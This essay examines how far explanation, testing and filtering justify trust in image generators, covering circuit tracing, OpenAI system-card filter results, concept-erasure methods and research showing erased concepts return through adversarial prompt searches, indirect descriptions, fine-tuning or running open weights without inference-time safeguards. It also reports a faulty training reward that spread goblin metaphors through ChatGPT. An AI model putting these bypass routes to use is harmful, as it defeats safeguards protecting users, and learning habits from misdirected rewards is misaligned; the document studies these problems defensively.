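The successful examples came from a broad search. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at 50 to 100 points in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, even if the test later failed. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it doesn't show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature would lead to an explanation.

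### Tracing one disturbing picture

Suppose the face in the window of the lemon picture is badly injured and appears with three seeds in a hundred. Suppose also that FLUX.1 schnell generated the picture, so transcoders are available.

The investigator first has to reproduce the picture from the exact prompt, seed and settings. If a chat model wrote the injury into the prompt, the investigator could trace circuits in that model too. That graph would end at the words the chat model wrote, and a separate graph of the image model would have to start from those words.

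Next, the investigator can find out when the face forms by completing half-finished latents with fresh noise. If the face keeps returning in completions that start from the second step or later, but not in those that start earlier, the cause probably lies in the first two steps.

The investigator then needs a target feature, which they could look for by comparing the activations at the window in runs with and without the face. FLUX.1 schnell has features for noses and beards, so it probably has one for faces in general. A feature for injured faces is less certain because transcoders, like sparse autoencoders, can miss rare content. Mazur and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from about 65,000 prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to an injured face, those pictures would include only six or seven.

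Their search tool would also make a rare feature hard to find, because it scores each feature by multiplying its peak strength by the square root of how often it is among the most active. A feature that is among the most active on one prompt in 10,000 therefore gets a tenth of the score of a feature with the same peak strength that is among the most active on one in 100.

If no suitable feature exists, the injury ends up in the error terms, and the trace fails at the first step. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when a language model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost everything in the graph at those words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder performed badly because the prompt was so unusual, and an unusual picture could cause the same problem.

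If there is a usable feature, the investigator can build graphs for pictures with and without the face. The method works even where the face feature is inactive, because it explains the feature's value before the ReLU. The graph of an empty window can therefore show what prevented the face from appearing. To compare 30 pictures of each kind, the investigator would have to generate about 1,000 pictures to get 30 with the face. Graphing each of the 60 pictures at all four steps would produce 240 graphs and take about 160 hours on one graphics processor. Inspecting 50 to 100 points in each graph would probably take longer than computing the graphs.

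The chain of causes breaks most seriously between denoising steps. Suppose a graph of the third step traces the injury to image patches that already contain a faint face. The second step produced those patches, after 41 blocks that the graphs leave out. The third step's graph has no connection to any feature in the second step's graph. The investigator would have to use judgment to choose a new target in the second step, and a wrong choice would produce a plausible chain of causes for something else.

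At the first step, the graph might lead to features on "old photograph" that activate portrait features, or mainly to the noise in the patches where the window will be. The investigator could test the second possibility by replacing only the noise in that region. If the first possibility is right, the graph still doesn't explain why the portrait features became active in the window rather than on the table, because it holds attention fixed.

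To test such a chain on the original model, an investigator would suppress the suspected features and check whether only the face disappears. As controls, they would suppress the same number of random features, and then the same number of features that are often active when the face appears. The suppression has to be moderate. When Mazur and colleagues moved objects from left to right by amplifying one feature and suppressing another, a factor of 10 usually worked, but a factor of 30 made 59 of 80 pictures unrecognizable.

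Removing the face would not prove the chain is right. Suppressing the cat features removed every cat but did not explain why the model ignored "without". The investigator should also activate the suspected features in runs with an empty window, and check whether an injured face appears much more often than when the control features are activated instead.

For models without transcoders, an investigator can test whole layers. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same seed. They replaced one layer's output in the first run with its output from the second, then measured how close the resulting picture came to the second picture. They found that a few layers had most of the influence on stereotypes in pictures of people at work. The same swap between prompts with and without "old photograph" could show which layers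 turn those words into a face, but not which features inside those layers are responsible.

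## What unexplained outputs mean for trust in image generators

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but users still have to decide how far to trust those models. They may trust that the system rarely produces disturbing pictures, that the company will block such pictures before users see them, or that the company has found and removed their cause.

Each kind of trust needs its own evidence. A company can estimate how rare disturbing pictures are by checking a large sample from ordinary requests. To measure blocking, it has to run its filters on pictures it already knows are bad and count how many they catch. A catch rate of 96%, for example, doesn't measure how many bad pictures there are. To show that it has removed a cause, the company has to show that the content doesn't come back by another route.

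### What OpenAI's safeguards check

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request, on all the text and pictures sent to the image generator, and on the finished picture. A reasoning model called the monitor performs the last two. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader used the consensus of ten judgments to decide which pictures broke the rules.

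| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share of those caught from the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught from the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The checks missed a larger share of the bad pictures in thinking mode, but there were fewer to catch because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. In both modes, a little under 0.9% of all the pictures were bad and got past the checks.

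These figures may be too optimistic for the innocent-looking requests to restore a missing photograph, where detection depends mostly on the picture check. That check alone missed 12.7% of the bad pictures in standard mode, compared with 3.9% for the two checks together. This is at best a rough guide, since an innocent request may lead to pictures that are easier or harder to recognize. The monitor could also do better if the chat model mentioned an injury in its description, because the monitor reads that text too.

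OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a similar test of two newer models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 for comparison. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The apparently large drop in violence and gore, from 1.93% with Images 2.0 to 0.64% with Sunburst, may be a difference of only six pictures, since these percentages fit nine and three unsafe pictures from a set of 467 prompts.

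Images 2.0 did worse here than in its system card, where the figure was about 0.9%. The tests may have used different prompts or versions of the safeguards, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also warns that its prompts don't represent ordinary use. The system cards therefore provide fairly good evidence about blocking but almost none about how often an ordinary user would see a disturbing picture.

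None of the checks uses the image model's activations, and the monitor could examine pictures from any other generator in the same way. OpenAI also acts on the models themselves by filtering harmful material out of the training data and training the thinking model to give safer responses. Both measures can make bad pictures rarer without anyone knowing which training images or model components would have produced them.

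### What 300,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a company wants to know how rare disturbing pictures are without explaining any of them. It draws $n$ requests at random from ordinary use, generates the pictures and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving for the limit gives

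$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. A hypothetical system that makes ten million pictures a day could still produce up to about 100 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests with no failures, which is three days of the system's output.

Small tests show much less. In the extremism category, the Images 2.5 system card reports no unsafe pictures shown from either new model. The percentages in that category imply at least 39 prompts. With 39 prompts, a clean result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 7.4% on prompts of that kind.

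The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the pictures recognizes every failure. If the checker notices only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 50,000, or 200 failures a day.

More seriously, the limit holds only for requests like those tested. Suppose that one request in a million asks for the restoration of a missing photograph, and that 3% of the resulting pictures are disturbing. A random sample of 300,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including even one such request. Then the idea spreads on social media, and these requests rise to one in a thousand. The system now receives 10,000 of them a day and produces 300 disturbing pictures, three times the limit the tests seemed to set, even though that limit was correct for the earlier mix of requests.

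An explanation would help even if it never led to a fix. If a developer knew that the chat model invents grim scenes whenever a request implies a lost photograph, they could test a thousand similar requests, including ones about missing drawings or scanned letters that no user had typed yet.

### Erasing a concept as a test of understanding

If researchers knew exactly how a model produces pictures of guns, they should be able to remove that ability without changing anything else the model does. Concept erasure is an attempt to do this by editing a trained model, which takes far less computation than retraining it on cleaned data. Researchers usually count the edit as a success if the model no longer draws a gun when someone asks for one.

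Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that two different changes could produce this result. The edit may have destroyed the model's ability to draw the concept, or taught the model to avoid drawing it when a prompt names it. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of objects and three art styles. The table shows how often software recognized the erased concept, both in pictures from ordinary prompts and after an automated search for other inputs that might produce it. The last column shows how often the software recognized unrelated concepts when a prompt asked for them.

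| Method | Ordinary prompt | After the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Before the search, UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, seemed almost as successful as the other methods at removing the concept. But the edit had mostly blocked the usual way of producing the concept, as with the pruned models that still contained memorized images. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less probable, held up under the search, but it also made the model much worse at drawing other things.

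As in the tests on memorized images, the search itself might have supplied the concept. It recovered almost nothing from the model trained with gradient ascent, so it can't create the concept in just any model, although that model was damaged in general and might have failed anyway. Lu and colleagues therefore used other tests. In one, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The erased concept appeared in 21.2% of pictures from the model edited with STEREO, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. A method can pass one test and fail another, so no single test shows that a concept is gone.

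A prompt can sometimes bring back a removed concept by describing it without naming it. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, removed "Formula 1 car" from a version of FLUX.1 dev. Prompts with the name then produced no pictures that software classified as Formula 1 cars, but an indirect description produced them up to 20% of the time. They also found that erasing Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4 affected similar characters, such as Donald Duck and Goofy, more than less similar ones. A precise understanding of how the model distinguishes these characters would presumably have avoided this.

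### SAeUron and the problem with features as controls

Most erasure methods change a model without showing what they have changed. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, wanted to remove concepts through features that people can inspect. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored each feature by how specific it is to a concept:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

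Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activation in pictures with the concept, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average in pictures without it. A feature that supplies 5% of all activity in pictures of dogs and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.049. A feature that supplies 4% in both kinds of picture scores zero. During generation, SAeUron multiplies the activations of the highest-scoring features by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept. It needed only about two features per object.

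In tests of SAeUron on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, software no longer recognized the unwanted style in 96.8% of pictures, or the unwanted object in 84.2%. After SAeUron removed a style, the software still recognized the remaining styles and the objects at least 98% of the time, but after it removed an object, the software recognized the styles only 76.8% of the time. *SAEmnesia* (2025) attributes SAeUron's difficulties partly to its training without labels, which can spread one concept over several features.

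A ruined picture also counts as a success on this benchmark, because software can't recognize the removed object in it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to check for this damage. The model found visible flaws in 57% of SAeUron's pictures after object removal, compared with 2% when nothing was removed. In a smaller check of SAEmnesia's pictures, people found flaws more often than the model did, so 57% may be too low. The flaws probably occur because multiplying a feature by a negative number produces activations unlike any the denoiser normally receives.

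Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to find the patches that showed the object, and replaced those patches' activations with activations from elsewhere in the picture. Flaws fell to 16.3%, while the object disappeared about as often as before. The features therefore worked well for locating a dog, but much less well for removing it.

Neither version withstood deliberate attempts to bring the object back. Cywiński and Deja had reported that an automated search for adversarial prompts reduced SAeUron's success only slightly. Cassano and colleagues used the same attack method and found that SAeUron's success at removing objects fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. The version that replaces the patches had a 28.3% success rate under the attack. SAeUron also leaves the model's weights unchanged and works only during image generation, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run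 it without SAeUron.

### Concepts that return later

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that further training on unrelated subjects can bring back an erased concept, even when nobody is trying to recover it. People who download an open-weight model often train it further, for instance so that it can draw their own dog.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then trained each resulting model on four pictures of a dog. The success rate on their basic test for guns rose from 2% to 24% with one widely used method, but only from 8% to 10% with another.

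Li and colleagues suggest that further training tends to preserve certain attention heads, and that an erasure lasts longer if it leaves those heads unchanged. The rate after the dog training was 34% when their method could change every head, and 6% when it left the 30 most stable heads unchanged. But leaving 30 random heads unchanged gave 4%, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that the stable heads are special. The stable heads did have an advantage on a harder test with adversarial prompts, where the rate was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads.

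Some researchers who develop methods for erasing concepts from image generators argue that safety has to be checked throughout a model's life, since a developer can't establish it with a single edit. They also acknowledge that methods like theirs offer no general guarantee if someone trains the model on the erased concept itself.

Recovering a concept doesn't prove that the model had kept it, though. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared features in an original model and an edited one, and added the original's response to the edited model's activations. In 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, the concept reappeared much more often than when they added random features. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted content in only 14 of 39.

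These results come from an exploratory search that partly reused the test scenes. For cats erased with UCE, the best result in the search was 76%. In a fresh test with everything fixed beforehand, software found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none for random features. The added signal also comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. So the edited model may have kept the ability to draw a cat, or it may only have followed the added signal. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept remained.

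### Control with a partial explanation

A developer may not need to remove a concept to keep it out of most pictures. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, intervene in the attention of FLUX.1 dev while it draws. They first train a simple classifier on labeled examples to find attention patterns that accompany unsafe pictures. At each denoising step, their method looks for a new attention pattern $\varphi$ that makes the following sum small:

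$$E(\varphi) + \lambda R(\varphi) + \frac{1}{\eta} D(\varphi)$$

$R$ measures how strongly the pattern resembles the unsafe ones, $E$ measures how far it is from a safe reference, and $D$ measures how far it is from what the model would otherwise have produced. Raising $\lambda$ makes the method stricter, and lowering $\eta$ keeps the pattern closer to the original.

The method was tested on a version of the model with an added component that makes nudity more likely. It reduced the share of pictures in which software detected nudity from 56.3% to 39.6% on a standard set of prompts, and from 81.5% to 70.5% on prompts designed to evade filters. Several erasure methods performed worse on this model, and one of them slightly increased nudity.

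The size of the improvement depends on which judge rates the pictures. A vision-language model rated 1.7% of the pictures from the standard prompts unsafe, down from 8.1%. The judges' ratings all show that the method helps, but their estimates of how much nudity remains differ greatly.

Azam and colleagues criticize earlier safeguards as patches made without an understanding of how unsafe content arises, but their own explanation is partial. Their classifier finds patterns that occur with nudity, and changing those patterns reduces it. This is good evidence that the patterns matter, but it doesn't show why a prompt leads to them. The method can control a known kind of content, but a developer would first need labeled examples of it, and nobody had examples of the missing-photograph pictures before people started posting them.

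### The goblins in ChatGPT

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's language models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this strange habit, which appeared in text rather than images, to one of the many small training incentives that shape a model's behavior.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from the training of its "Nerdy" personality, a setting that changes its writing style. A reward signal meant to mark good answers during training happened to favor creature metaphors. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the other styles. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to those styles. OpenAI switched the personality off in March and removed the faulty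 reward.

This comes much closer to the third kind of trust, in which the company knows the cause and has removed it. But the investigators had advantages that are hard to reproduce with pictures. Software can count the word "goblin" in millions of responses, but it has no similar marker to search for in disturbing pictures. The habit was also common and concentrated in one setting.

The published explanation for the goblins is about incentives, and doesn't require knowing which features produce them. Access to records of training and use probably mattered more than access to activations. A similar investigation of the restored photographs would start with the share of disturbing pictures under each version, mode and setting, which only the company can look up.

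### Does trust require an explanation?

People who think trust in an image generator should depend on explaining its outputs can point to the limits of testing. A clean record covers only the requests someone thought to test, while a correct explanation also predicts what will happen with others. Concept erasure strengthens their case, because two models can produce equally harmless images from ordinary prompts even though one can still draw the erased concept, and judging them only by their usual output would miss that difference.

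Explaining one failure doesn't rule out others with different causes. Current explanations also leave out a great deal, even for a single feature in a single picture. If companies had to explain every strange picture before releasing an image generator, they couldn't release any, even those that rarely do harm.

One argument for relying on tests and filters is that people already rely on other complex products without fully understanding them. Doctors used general anesthetics for well over a century without a full account of how they work, because they could measure the risks and watch the patient. Similarly, a filter that checks the finished picture can block a violent scene without the company having to know whether the violence came from the chat model's description, a memorized photograph or an unlucky seed.

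The comparison with medicine has weak points. Patients don't usually try to make an anesthetic fail, while some users spend hours trying to get forbidden pictures. OpenAI also replaced Images 2.0 in ChatGPT with Images 2.5 in less than five months, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Filters can also only catch what they recognize in a picture. A near-copy of a stranger's portrait may look like any other portrait, and a picture of pigs in a sunny field doesn't break any rules.

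A third view is that outsiders need access to the weights and training data more than they need any particular explanation or test result. Without access, they can't check a company's explanation, trace a portrait to its source or find out whether an erased concept is still there. Shi and colleagues needed the weights of both the original and the edited model for their audit. Access also lets outsiders re-examine a model when better methods become available.

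Access doesn't guarantee answers, however. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have been public since 2022, and researchers still can't say where in the model its memorized images are stored. Publishing weights also lets people switch off safeguards such as SAeUron, or undo an erasure with further training. A company could avoid these risks by letting independent auditors work on its computers, under an agreement that allows them to publish what they find.

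The amount of evidence needed should depend on the potential harm. A low measured rate and a decent filter are probably enough for a surreal man with the head of a fish, but they aren't enough for a private photograph memorized by a model that anyone can download, because the filter isn't part of the model file. An auditor at OpenAI could start with the easiest of these measurements, a random sample of ordinary requests and the images users saw, since neither system card gives a failure rate for those.
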